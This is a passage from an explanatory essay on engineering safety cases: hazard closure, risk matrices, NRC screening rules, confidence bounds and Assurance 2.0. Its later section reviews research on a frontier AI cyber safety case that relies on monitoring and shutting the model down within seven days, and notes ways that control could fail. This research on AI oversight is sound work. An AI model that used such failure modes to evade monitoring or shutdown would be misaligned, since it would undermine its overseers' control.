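Some evidence only exists once people are using the system. Engineers cannot observe how a seal ages over twenty years until one has been in use that long. The Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts that full validation of a reactor's safety case has to wait until the equipment is designed in detail, or until construction and testing. If every claim needed complete evidence before work could proceed, engineers could never collect the evidence that comes from building and using the system.

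Staged claims solve most of this problem. Before a trial, the author only needs to show that the trial is safe for the people taking part, not that the system is safe for twenty years of public use. The UK Ministry of Defence expects one safety case report before user trials and another before a system enters service. An author can also close a hazard that develops slowly with a control that works from the first day. For the seal, the control could be an inspection every six months, with evidence that a worn seal takes at least two years to fail and that inspectors reliably notice the wear.

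Operation is also a poor source of evidence about rare accidents. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that H5 causes a fatal accident no more than once in 100,000 years of use, the operator would need about 300,000 years of use without one. A fleet of 1,000 machines would need 300 years to accumulate that much use. For hazards like this, the author has to rely mainly on analysis and on tests of the individual controls, most of which can happen before operation begins.

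Staging requires someone to keep track of what is left. For the EPR, the Office for Nuclear Regulation set 17 points during construction by which the operator had to resolve the regulator's assessment findings. These did not match the four points in the operator's own schedule, and the regulator later called the arrangement unhelpful. For the AP1000, it let the operator decide the dates. That is more practical, but it gives the operator more say over how long a finding stays open.

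### H1 to H4 are controlled

Under this rule, the author of the ten-hazard example must replace "the system is acceptably safe" with "H1 to H4 are controlled". The author can add that these four hazards together contribute a risk of about 4 in 100,000 a year, but cannot present that figure as the risk of the whole system or call the system 40% safe.

Even the smaller claim needs checking. Suppose the control for H2 is an electric alarm and H7 is a failure of the power supply. The evidence for H2 then holds only if the power stays on, which nobody has shown. The UK Ministry of Defence asks project staff to look for such links between entries. If the reviewer finds this one, the author must either show that the alarm has its own battery or shrink the claim again, to H1, H3 and H4.

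The reviewer might then issue an interim acceptance that lists H5 to H10 by number, each with a plan and a date, and allow tests with no people nearby. If one of H5 and H6 occurs only in rain and the other only at night, restricting the machine to dry weather and daylight would deal with both. H7 to H10 would remain, so under this rule the author could not yet claim that the machine is acceptably safe even under those restrictions.

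## The view that evidence should be concentrated where the risk is

Other engineers would ask for more evidence on the hazards that could add more to the total risk. They would want a detailed analysis of any hazard that could use up most of the risk limit. For a hazard that could add almost nothing, they would accept a short argument that its risk is small, even if nobody has shown that its control works. On this view, the ten-hazard safety case may support the claim about the whole system even if some of the ten entries are still open.

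### The case for uneven evidence

Safety teams have limited time, and one risk can be thousands of times greater than another. Suppose H7 causes a fatal accident once in 1,000 years on average and H8 once in 10 million years. Making H7 1% less likely would prevent a hundred times as many accidents as removing H8 altogether. If a team divides its time equally between them, the time it spends on H8 will prevent almost no accidents.

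Treating all risks equally can also hide the large ones from the reader. Haddon-Cave listed this among a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases, calling it "wood-for-the-trees". He also thought safety cases cost far too much for the risks they dealt with, and made "proportionate" one of his six principles for future ones. McDermid and Kelly, whose advice he endorsed, wanted managers to prioritize the most significant risks when accepting risks and when spending money to reduce them. They considered this the real point of the ALARP test.

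Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003), in *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, make a similar point about major-hazard industries such as chemicals and railways. They argue that "we have a procedure for every hazard" is less convincing than a reasoned explanation of why the safety arrangements suit the organisation and its activities. In their view, a safety case needs a hazard log only if the log makes the argument sounder or stronger.

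The British military's work on a new version of the Chinook helicopter is a current example. The Chinook has been in service since 1961, and engineers are assessing the new version without starting from scratch. *Delivering Safety Safely* (Summers, 2025), a lecture on the project, describes a working group that concentrates on anything novel and on shortfalls against the requirements, including 46 non-compliant items from the hazard assessments. Long service is weak evidence by itself, as the Nimrod showed after 30 years of flying, so the approach depends on finding every change that could make the old record irrelevant.

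### Ranking hazards with a risk matrix

To concentrate evidence where the risk is, a team needs a rough idea of which hazards carry the most risk before it does the analysis. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood bands against severity bands. Each cell has a colour or class that determines what happens to the hazards in it. In the scheme Summers presents, work may not proceed with a class A risk. The responsible authority can accept a class B risk only if reducing it further is impracticable, a class C risk if there is adequate control, and a class D risk simply by agreeing to it.

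In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved, in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Two invented hazards show how:

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 9 in 100,000 | 11 in 100,000 |
| Likelihood band | Remote (below 1 in 10,000) | Occasional (1 in 10,000 or more) |
| Deaths if it happens | 9 | 1 |
| Severity band | Critical (1 to 9 deaths) | Critical (1 to 9 deaths) |
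| Expected deaths per year | 81 in 100,000 | 11 in 100,000 |

The two hazards are in the same severity band and B is in the higher likelihood band, so a risk matrix that ranks the two cells differently puts B first, even though A kills about seven times as many people on average.

Better bands would not solve this, because risk here is likelihood multiplied by severity, so hazards of equal risk lie along a curve on the grid, while the cells are rectangles. Wherever two cells share an edge, some points in the lower-ranked cell carry more risk than some points in the higher-ranked one. Cox showed that a designer can keep the top and bottom categories in the right order only if no top-category cell shares an edge with a bottom-category cell, and even then neighbouring categories can be in the wrong order. He also showed that if more severe hazards tend to be less likely, as is often the case,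 a matrix can do worse than ranking at random.

Risk classes also cannot be added up, so ten hazards in the lowest class might together pose a negligible risk or one above the limit. And a hazard's class depends on a judgement of likelihood that may rest on little evidence, like the grade of "improbable" that helped make H73 "Tolerable" on the Nimrod. A matrix is useful for deciding which hazards to examine first, but a low class is a poor reason not to examine a hazard at all.

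### How US nuclear regulators use risk estimates

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses estimated frequencies instead. The owner of a nuclear plant builds a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that traces the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident, estimates how often each would occur, and adds up the frequencies. One of the main measures is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year.

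Owners mostly use these models to justify changes, such as allowing a cooling system to be out of service for seven days instead of three. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174, gives the basic rules. If a change would add less than 1 in a million a year to the core damage frequency, the NRC will normally consider it even if nobody has calculated the plant's total. If the increase would be between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year, the owner must also reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 a year. The NRC would not normally consider an increase above 1 in 100,000 a year.

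A small increase in risk is only one of five conditions the change must meet. It must also comply with the regulations, maintain safety margins, and preserve "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection in case one fails. Afterwards, the owner must monitor the change's effects.

A companion document, Regulatory Guide 1.200, explains how an owner can show that the PRA is good enough. *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, NRC's list of guides, lists the third revision, from December 2020, as the latest. If an owner follows the guide, NRC reviewers do not have to examine the whole model in depth and can concentrate on key assumptions and areas that worried the peer reviewers. They may still look more deeply at applications that involve novel methods or unusual circumstances.

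These rules may soon change. In August 2026 the NRC invited comments on a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (NRC, 2026). The following month, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), it proposed a broad overhaul of reactor regulation that would make more use of risk estimates.

### Screening a hazard out

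*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out the NRC's rules for hazards that a PRA leaves out. The plant's owner can start with qualitative screening, which needs no frequencies. A hazard can be screened out if, for example, it cannot occur close enough to affect the plant or the analysis of another hazard already includes it.

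Several restrictions make this harder to abuse. The owner has to check the reason for excluding a hazard separately for each mode of operation, because a hazard that is harmless at full power may matter during a shutdown. Analysts normally have to walk through the plant to confirm that the reason holds. They may not screen out an accident by assuming that operators will step in and bring it under control. They also may not exclude a hazard just because the plant meets its design requirements for it, since the remaining risk could be too large to ignore.

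If no such reason is available, the owner can use numerical screening. Drouin and colleagues give three thresholds for an initiating event, the fault or disturbance that starts an accident:

| Frequency of the event | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million a year | It is less than 10% of the core damage frequency from internal events, and core damage would require at least two further safety trains to fail independently |
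| Below 1 in 10 million a year | It is less than 1% of that core damage frequency, and the event does not damage the core directly or defeat the containment |
| Below 1 in 100 million a year | None |

An event has to be rarer to be excluded if there are fewer protections to keep it from causing a serious accident. The owner must also check milder versions of the same hazard. The worst conceivable flood may be rare enough to exclude, but a flood that comes once in 100 years might still do enough damage to matter.

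### Bounding analysis

The owner needs a number to compare a hazard with a threshold, but may not need a detailed model to get one. A bounding analysis uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate instead. For a fire in one room, an analyst could take the highest plausible frequency of fires, assume that each one destroys all the equipment in the room, and give no credit for sprinklers. If the result is still below the threshold, the analyst can stop, because a more realistic analysis would only lower it.

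The estimate has to be pessimistic about both frequency and consequences, and cover the full range of possible events. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a PRA that omits pipe breaks that drain a reactor's coolant. An analysis of breaks from 8 to 24 inches across would not be bounding, because a smaller or larger break might be worse.

If the bound is too high, the owner can replace some of the pessimistic assumptions with more realistic ones and recalculate it. This saves effort, since only hazards that fail the crude test get a finer one. But if a hazard could still affect the decision and the NRC has endorsed a standard for modelling it, the owner must build the full model or change the application so that the hazard no longer affects the decision.

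### The combined check and the limits of the decision

If a threshold applied only to individual hazards, an author could divide one large accident sequence into a hundred variants and exclude each one as too small. The NRC therefore also limits the total exclusions. An individual accident sequence may be left out if it contributes less than 1% of the core damage frequency for its hazard, but all the excluded sequences together must stay below 5%. If they exceed that limit, the owner has to lower the individual threshold.

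When the owner cannot screen out a hazard and does not want to model it, the remaining option is to limit the decision. For instance, if the PRA does not cover fires, the owner can redesign the proposed change so that it affects no equipment that protects the plant in a fire. The change then leaves the fire risk the same, so nobody needs to know how large that risk is.

This works because the NRC is judging a change. The ten-hazard safety case is about the total, and an unknown part of a total stays unknown even if it does not change. Its author could limit the decision only by restricting the system's use so that the hazard cannot arise, for example by keeping the machine out of the rain to deal with H5.

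### The ten hazards as a risk budget

The ten-hazard system has a limit of 10 in 100,000 a year, which the author can treat as a budget. Suppose the author does bounding analyses of H5 to H8. For H5, records show that the initiating fault occurs at most once in 10,000 years of use, and tests show that an independent guard fails to stop it at most 1 time in 100. If every failure of the guard kills somebody, H5 causes a fatal accident at most once in a million years. The author gets the same bound for H6, and 1 in 100,000 a year for each of H7 and H8.

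| Hazards | Basis | Combined risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| H1 to H4 | Detailed evidence, 1 in 100,000 each | 4 in 100,000 |
| H5 and H6 | Bounds of 1 in a million each | 0.2 in 100,000 |
| H7 and H8 | Bounds of 1 in 100,000 each | 2 in 100,000 |
| H1 to H8 | | 6.2 in 100,000 |
| Left for H9 and H10 | | 3.8 in 100,000 |

The system meets its limit if H9 and H10 together add no more than 3.8 in 100,000. The claim about the whole system now depends on these two hazards, and the author knows how strong the evidence about them has to be.

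The figure of 3.8 can change, because the bounds are deliberately too high. Suppose the author can only get H9 and H10 down to 5 in 100,000 together, which would bring the total to 11.2. A closer look at H7 and H8 might then reduce their bounds to 2 in a million each. That would lower the total by 1.6 in 100,000 to 9.6, just within the limit, without any new evidence about H9 or H10.

However, a total so close to the limit would need a stronger argument. NRC staff accept a qualitative argument about missing hazards if the margin is large, but they want a convincing case, and sometimes more analysis, if the modelled risks alone come close to the limit. The reviewer of the ten-hazard safety case should apply the same standard, since a small error in any of the bounds could push the total of 9.6 over the limit.

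H7 and H8 appear as large as H1 in the budget, but their figures are upper limits and the true risks may be far smaller, so the budget does not show which controls are worth improving. Drouin and colleagues warn that pessimistic estimates distort rankings in this way and can mask the risks that matter most.

Nor does meeting the budget satisfy the ALARP test, which applies even to a system well below its limit.

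Until somebody bounds H9 and H10, supporters of this view have to reject the claim, as supporters of the strict rule would. The two groups disagree about the work that remains. Under the strict rule, the author still has to close six hazards. Supporters of this view would accept the bounds for H5 to H8 and have the author spend the remaining time on H9 and H10. The difference is small for H5, whose bound already relies on tests of the guard, and larger for a hazard so rare that it could be ignored even if its control failed every time.

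### Bounding a hazard that nobody understands

Critics of screening point out that the author has to judge a hazard's size using the same thin knowledge that left it unanalysed.

The best reply is that setting an upper limit on a risk takes less knowledge than estimating it. An analyst who does not know how a fire would spread can assume that it destroys everything in the room. If the analyst also does not know how often fires start, they cannot set a low limit, and the hazard stays in the risk budget at a high figure, which counts against the author's safety argument.

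The same rule would have helped with H73 on the Nimrod, because the project team had little basis for rating its frequency as low. A bounding analysis would have had to assume that leaks were fairly common and that any fire in the bay would destroy the aircraft, and H73 would probably not have passed on those assumptions.

But this protection works only if the analyst is pessimistic about the right things. An analyst who has not thought of a route to an accident cannot include it in the worst case. Drouin and colleagues define a credible outcome as one that relevant experts can believe and that has a sound technical basis, so the bound leaves out whatever those experts overlook. They also let decision makers decide whether a value with a 5% chance of being too low counts as a bound. Accidents have shown that some reasonable-looking exclusions were wrong.

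The NRC concedes that the size of an unanalysed risk is difficult, "if not impossible", to determine. It relies on defence in depth partly for this reason, since a second barrier may stop an accident that no analyst foresaw. New safety issues also keep emerging even in a mature industry, so the NRC allows only small increases in risk, although it could in theory allow larger ones. A safety case that uses the NRC's screening rules without these other protections is therefore weaker than the NRC's approach.

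### Many small exclusions

Small risks can also add up to a large one. A team that leaves out 200 events, each with a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, has left out a total risk of 2 in 100,000 a year, which is more than half of what remains for H9 and H10.

The combined limit works well for exclusions with a numerical risk estimate. In the ten-hazard example, the author does even better by keeping every bound in the total, so small risks still count. But a hazard excluded for a qualitative reason adds nothing to the sum, even if the reason is wrong. The NRC's 5% is also a share of only the risk included in the model, so it can look reassuringly small when a lot of risk has been left out. Analysts can find out how much is missing only by widening the assessment and measuring the difference.

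### Dependent hazards

The NRC justifies adding up the results for different hazards on the grounds that the hazards are independent, but in many systems they are not. Suppose again that H7 is a power supply failure and the control for H2 is an electric alarm.

Adding the separate chances still gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one accident happens, even if the accidents are connected. But the separate figures may be wrong. Suppose H2 would cause a fatal accident once in 1,000 years without its alarm, and its estimate of 1 in 100,000 assumes that the power is always on. If the power is off 1% of the time, the risk from H2 roughly doubles, and the total for H1 to H8 rises from 6.2 to about 7.2 in 100,000. If the power is off 5% of the time, the total is about 11 in 100,000, and the system exceeds its limit even if H9 and H10 add nothing.

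Drouin and colleagues require analysts to look for such links before they exclude anything. For instance, similar components may all fail in the same earthquake. The usual threshold for leaving a component out of a model does not apply if several systems share it. If an accident requires three human errors, each with a probability of 1 in 100, multiplying the probabilities gives 1 in a million. But one operator who falls ill could make all three errors, so the guidance suggests using no less than 1 in 100,000 for the combination unless a detailed analysis of the dependencies justifies a lower figure.

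There is no equally simple minimum for links between machines. Before relying on the total of 6.2, whoever wrote the ten-hazard safety case would have to check what a power failure does to the controls for each of the other nine hazards, including the guard that keeps H5 at 1 in a million.

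## The view that missing evidence is doubt to be weighed

Some engineers would accept a claim about the whole system despite missing evidence, provided the author states how much doubt the gap leaves and the reviewer finds that doubt small enough. On this view, the six open hazards in the ten-hazard example lower the reviewer's confidence in the safety case but do not automatically defeat it. The reviewer has to work out how much confidence is lost.

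Every safety case leaves some doubt, so supporters of this view see an open hazard as a large instance of the doubt reviewers already deal with. But nobody agrees on how to measure that doubt. Rushby found no satisfactory or generally accepted way to assess an argument whose steps give good reasons but not proof. Proposals since then range from an organised list of doubts to a single probability.

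### Assurance deficits and the confidence argument

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues use the term "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in a safety argument. Evidence may be missing or weaker than it looks. For example, software tests can mislead if the testers accidentally ran a different version from the one in use.

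Authors often mix their reasons for thinking the system is safe with their reasons for trusting the evidence. Hawkins and colleagues think this produces long, rambling arguments with weaknesses that are easy to overlook. They recommend writing two linked arguments instead. The safety argument deals only with the hazards and their controls, and the confidence argument explains why a reader should believe each step of it. For example, a test of the alarm that controls H2 belongs in the safety argument, while evidence that the testers followed the procedure belongs in the confidence argument.

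The author needs a piece of confidence argument for each assertion in the safety argument that a set of smaller claims is enough to establish a larger one, that background information such as the hazard list is right, or that an item of evidence supports its claim. For each one, the author gives positive grounds, identifies the deficits, and shows that any remaining deficits are acceptable. A deficit can be acceptable because the missing evidence would probably not contradict the claim, or because the rest of the argument would still hold if it did.

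Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary insulin pump. The safety argument relies on the pump's design document, which a commercial word processor could have corrupted. They consider this deficit acceptable because nobody has reported such a fault in the software and tests of the finished pump would probably reveal an error in the document.

The same test is much harder to pass for H7. Suppose again that H7 is a failure of the power supply and that nobody has tested its control. Nothing else in the safety case would make up for a bad result, so the author has to argue that the result would probably be good. That takes knowledge of the power supply that the author does not yet have.

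Hawkins and colleagues call deficits like this "blind spots" and use them to direct the search for counter-evidence. If nobody has checked a program for infinite loops, the reviewer should ask how likely a check would be to find one. The author can then change the design, restrict the system's use, add an independent source of evidence, or improve the existing evidence. The effort should be in proportion to the risk the deficit poses. The reviewer should also check whether several deficits have a common cause, since they could then all turn out badly at once.

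The insulin pump's safety argument has a claim for every credible hazard on its list, from electric shock to infection. The confidence argument is meant to support those claims, so it is a poor substitute for a claim the author never argued for.

### A conservative bound on the risk

A reviewer who calls a deficit "acceptable" has not said how large it is. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out the worst-case risk implied by a given amount of doubt. Their formula is for the probability that a system fails on demand, but it works equally well for the probability of a fatal accident in a year.

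Suppose the reviewer is confident, with probability 1 − x, that the yearly chance of an accident is at most y. The remaining x is the doubt. The reviewer has not said how far below y the chance might be if the claim is right, or how far above y if it is wrong. The calculation therefore takes the worst value in each case:

- If the claim is right, which has probability 1 − x, the chance of an accident is y.
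- If the claim is wrong, which has probability x, an accident is certain.

The expected chance of an accident is therefore at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

In the ten-hazard example, y is the limit of 0.0001. A reviewer who is 95% confident that the system meets it has a doubt of x = 0.05, which is generous to an author who has not assessed six of the ten hazards. The bound is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 = 0.050095,

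or about 1 in 20 a year. This is 500 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. If the author somehow justified a limit of 1 in a million with the same 95% confidence, the bound would still be about 1 in 20. More precise estimates for H1 to H4 would hardly change it either, as long as the reviewer's doubt comes from the other six hazards.

To keep the expected chance below 0.001, which is already ten times the limit, x has to be below about 0.0009, so the reviewer would need to be 99.91% confident in the claim. To meet the limit itself, the author would have to claim a stricter figure, such as 1 in 100,000, and justify 99.991% confidence in it. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this is very demanding. If the requirement were 1 in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence, and they doubt that anyone would believe an expert who claimed that much.

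Safety assessors already make a rough adjustment of this kind. Many industries sort safety functions into "safety integrity levels". A level 2 function fails between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed, and a level 1 function can fail ten times as often. If the evidence points to level 2 but leaves some doubt, assessors often treat the function as level 1. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, doubts about how engineers had developed the main protection system's software weakened the reliability claim tenfold.

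Bloomfield and colleagues also ran an experiment with 12 safety experts from several European countries, who judged a safety function in four rounds as they received more information. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it was at level 2 or better. But their judgements implied an average failure probability of 1 in 100, the boundary between levels 1 and 2, because a small chance that the function is very bad raises the average a lot.

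### When the worst case is too harsh

The bound assumes that if the claim is wrong, somebody will certainly die within the year. This is reasonable for a hazard that nobody has examined, but too harsh if the author has separate evidence that limits how wrong the claim can be.

Suppose the author can show that the true risk is at most 100 times the limit, or 1 in 100 a year, even if the main argument fails. With the same doubt of 5%, the expected chance is then at most

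0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595.

This is still about six times the limit, but more than 80 times lower than before. The expected chance would stay below 0.001 even with a doubt of 9%. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that one could assume a factor of 100, but warn that this is harder to defend than assuming the worst case.

Strigini (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why regulators welcome seemingly superfluous evidence for weaker claims. The main claim is uncertain, so a second argument for a looser limit serves as a fallback, reducing the risk if the first argument is wrong. For the ten-hazard system, the fallback might be a fence that keeps people away from the machine whatever goes wrong inside it. The fallback has to cover the open hazards too, so the fence would not help if H9 were a fault that throws debris over it.

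The worst case also becomes too pessimistic once people have used the system safely for a while. One accident-free year, for example, rules out the possibility that an accident is certain every year. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which combines prior confidence with a record of failure-free operation. If engineers start out 95% confident that the system has no critical faults and then see it run for some time without failure, they can expect it to run for about ten times as long again without a critical failure.

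In the ten-hazard example, suppose the reviewer has a doubt of 5% and the system then runs for ten years without an accident. The worst remaining case is an accident risk of roughly 1 in 11 a year. A much higher risk would probably have caused an accident already, and a much lower one would contribute less to the expected chance. Updating on the ten safe years lowers the reviewer's bound from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 500. An operator relying on experience alone would need far longer to reach this bound, because they would lack the reviewer's initial evidence that the system is probably safe.

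This does little to help the people who use the machine in its first year. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a system could start with a provisional rating that improves with experience, but they want the risk analysis to include the initial period of greater risk.

### Eliminative argumentation

A reviewer who distrusts such probabilities can track the doubts themselves. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, base confidence in an argument on how many reasons for doubt its author has removed. This method is called eliminative argumentation, and a specific reason for doubt is called a defeater. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

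Defeaters can attack different parts of an argument:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim itself may be false. The hazard H7 is a rebutting defeater for the claim that the system is safe.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a faulty instrument in the tests of H1.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence may not support the claim even if it is accurate. For instance, the alarm for H2 may have worked in every test, but only because the power stayed on.

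The author lists the defeaters, shows which ones the evidence eliminates, and reports having removed i of n doubts. If the ten hazards were the only defeaters in the example, the author would have removed four of ten. This does not mean that the system has a 40% chance of being safe, because the doubts may differ greatly in importance and nobody has estimated how likely any of them is to be justified.

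The advantage is that the reviewer can see which doubts remain. Resolving nine of ten doubts may be enough if the last one concerns a rare and minor version of H5, but not if it concerns H7. The method does not set a threshold, so the reviewer still has to judge what is enough.

The total n also depends on how hard people have looked for hazards, so a longer hazard log again brings a penalty. Using a count of hazards to measure safety has other difficulties as well.

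### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, who helped derive the conservative bound, and John Rushby combine several of these ideas in a method called Assurance 2.0. They judge a safety case by its logic, the probability that its claims are true, how well it stands up to challenge, and the risks that remain.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, December 2025) sets out the latest version of the method. The reviewer first checks that each claim follows from the claims and evidence below it, then looks for defeaters. Estimates of probability come only after both steps. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict.

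An author can refute a defeater, or change the system or the argument to remove it. The author may also accept it as a residual doubt, but only after showing that its risk is negligible. Suppose a program that checks software for errors reports some minor warnings that remain unresolved. The reviewer considers how many there are, how likely they are to indicate real faults, and how serious those faults could be. A few dozen warnings might be acceptable where several hundred would not.

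Bloomfield and Rushby require the author to resolve unfinished parts of a safety argument before anyone estimates confidence in it. In the ten-hazard safety case, goals G5 to G10 are unfinished, so it is too early to estimate a probability. The best-developed version of this view therefore comes close to the strict rule that every identified hazard must be closed. It is more flexible about small doubts in a finished argument, but the author still cannot substitute 60% confidence in the whole system for the missing work on six hazards.

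Bloomfield and Rushby still see a use for numbers, mainly in deciding where a less critical system can do with less evidence and in comparing different arguments. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on software for Assurance 2.0, says explicitly that the overall decision does not rest on probabilistic doubt.

One reason to express likelihood in numbers is that words are ambiguous. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American officials understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways, which contributed to the failure. AI companies that rate likelihood in words risk the same confusion. But numbers can also falsely reassure people. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby cite both examples.

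The first version of Assurance 2.0 had two simple formulas for calculating confidence. The product method multiplies the confidence in each supporting claim, which assumes the claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower limit on confidence whether or not the claims are independent. If the ten-hazard safety case were finished, with 99% confidence in each of its ten goals, the product method would give 90.4% for all ten together and the sum of doubts would give at least 90%.

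Both formulas lower the confidence at every level of a large argument, so the result at the top is always very low. They also give a lower result when an author breaks a vague claim into several precise ones. Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend them only for some kinds of step. Their new method takes account of why a claim rests on several others. For example, if two claims describe different checks for the same fault, the second should raise confidence. If testing finds 90% of the faults in a program and a separate analysis finds 90% of those that testing missed, the two together find 99%.

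This does not help with the open hazards. H1 to H10 are different ways of getting hurt, so good evidence about H1 is not a second check on H7.

### Graydon and Holloway's test of numerical methods

Other researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 of them, described in 15 papers, for NASA. The journal *Safety Science* published their paper in 2017.

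Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one statement depends on others. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, which keep uncertainty separate from disbelief, so that "nobody has tested it" and "it failed the test" get different scores. The last method uses weighted averages.

Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce the example in each proposal, to make sure they understood the method, and succeeded for ten of the twelve. They then looked for cases where the method would give an implausible answer. Where possible, they made only small changes to the original example and kept its structure and weights, so that a defender could not easily accuse them of misusing the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve.

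A weighted average can mislead. Suppose an author has complete confidence in the controls for nine hazards and none in the control for H7. An equally weighted average gives a reassuring 90%, although H7 alone could put the system far over its limit.

A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it does. Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that an imperfect method might still beat the alternatives on average. Showing that would require controlled experiments or studies of past systems, but most of the proposals offered only a worked example with a plausible answer. Only two of the 12 included any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service.

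Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 differs from these methods because reviewers check the logic first, so they do not rely on the numbers to make up for a bad argument. In 2025 they went through the counterexamples and showed that their new method avoids them. This is an improvement, but it falls short of what Graydon and Holloway asked for, because a method can avoid every known counterexample and still give poor estimates when ordinary engineers use it under pressure.

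In interviews about how people gain confidence in safety cases, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone can reduce varied, qualitative evidence to a single reliable number. However, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), most of them at the certification company DNV, hold that judging whether there are sufficient grounds for confidence requires a measure and a way to carry it through the argument.

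### A trial on a frontier AI safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It uses an existing safety case template whose top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The template is an inability argument, which is an argument that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm.

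Part of the template deals with new kinds of cyberattack. Developers cannot test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on detecting them after release. Barrett and colleagues expanded this into a claim that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They gave each part an invented level of confidence:

| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence that the evidence is suitable |
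|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day | 60% | 80% |
| Staff update the safety case within 5 days | 90% | 90% |
| The model goes offline within 1 more day | 80% | 70% |

The seventh part, which has 80% confidence, is an assumption that the three steps follow one another without delay. The product method gives 17% confidence in the whole claim. The doubts add up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts method gives zero.

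Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the seven-day claim and found that each of the seven parts would need about 99.3% confidence. They consider this extremely difficult to achieve, and a complete safety case has many more than seven parts.

The 99.3% figure depends on how the doubts are related. If all seven parts could only fail together, 95% confidence in each would be enough. Barrett and colleagues point out that the three steps might share a budget and a team, so their doubts probably overlap somewhat. The calculation also treats the separate deadlines as essential, although a developer who takes two days to detect an attack could still meet the seven-day limit by updating the safety case in four. The ten-hazard system could also meet its overall limit with one hazard over its share. So 99.3% is better read as a warning about how fast small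 doubts build up than as a standard every part must meet.

The method was more useful for deciding what to work on first. Barrett and colleagues considered two defeaters. The first was that conventional attacks of a new type have gone undetected for many weeks, and the second was that managers under pressure to keep a system running have ignored shutdown procedures. In their example, refuting the first would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%, while refuting the second would raise it to only 20%. The first remained the higher priority after they also considered how likely each defeater was to be right and how much work it would take to investigate.

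Barrett and colleagues tried to get probabilities for such questions with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, compare them and revise. They used language models as the experts because they did not have the time or access to recruit people. The procedure is easy to repeat, which helps an outside reviewer check it. But a panel of models can give the same wrong answer every time, and the researchers expect human experts to remain involved for now.

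They also found a problem that better arithmetic would not solve. The template uses monitoring because nobody can foresee the new attacks. If the monitoring might miss some of them, Assurance 2.0 requires the author to assess the risk from that residual doubt, which means estimating the harm from attacks nobody can foresee. The author therefore has no basis for calling the residual doubt negligible. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, so that the safety argument depends less on predicting the attack.

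They conclude, as Bloomfield and Rushby had, that the numbers are more useful for comparisons than as absolute measures of confidence. They think a more realistic aim is for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how carefully the developer has tried to reduce them. They also recommend that people outside the company search for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

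A follow-up paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), asks whether the decision-maker understands the argument and its gaps. The decision-maker writes down what they do not understand and whether it matters. The researchers worked through an example in which an imaginary robot manufacturer decides whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone. They also found that the manufacturer would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which it could build into its own safety case, but that frontier AI developers do not currently provide one.

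## The view that reviewers should look for harm, not check the argument

Critics of safety cases want reviewers to start by searching for ways the system could cause harm, rather than with the author's argument. An author who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to gather favourable evidence, so the hazards left without evidence may well be worse than the rest. For this reason, the critics want reviewers to investigate gaps in the evidence.

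### Confirmation bias

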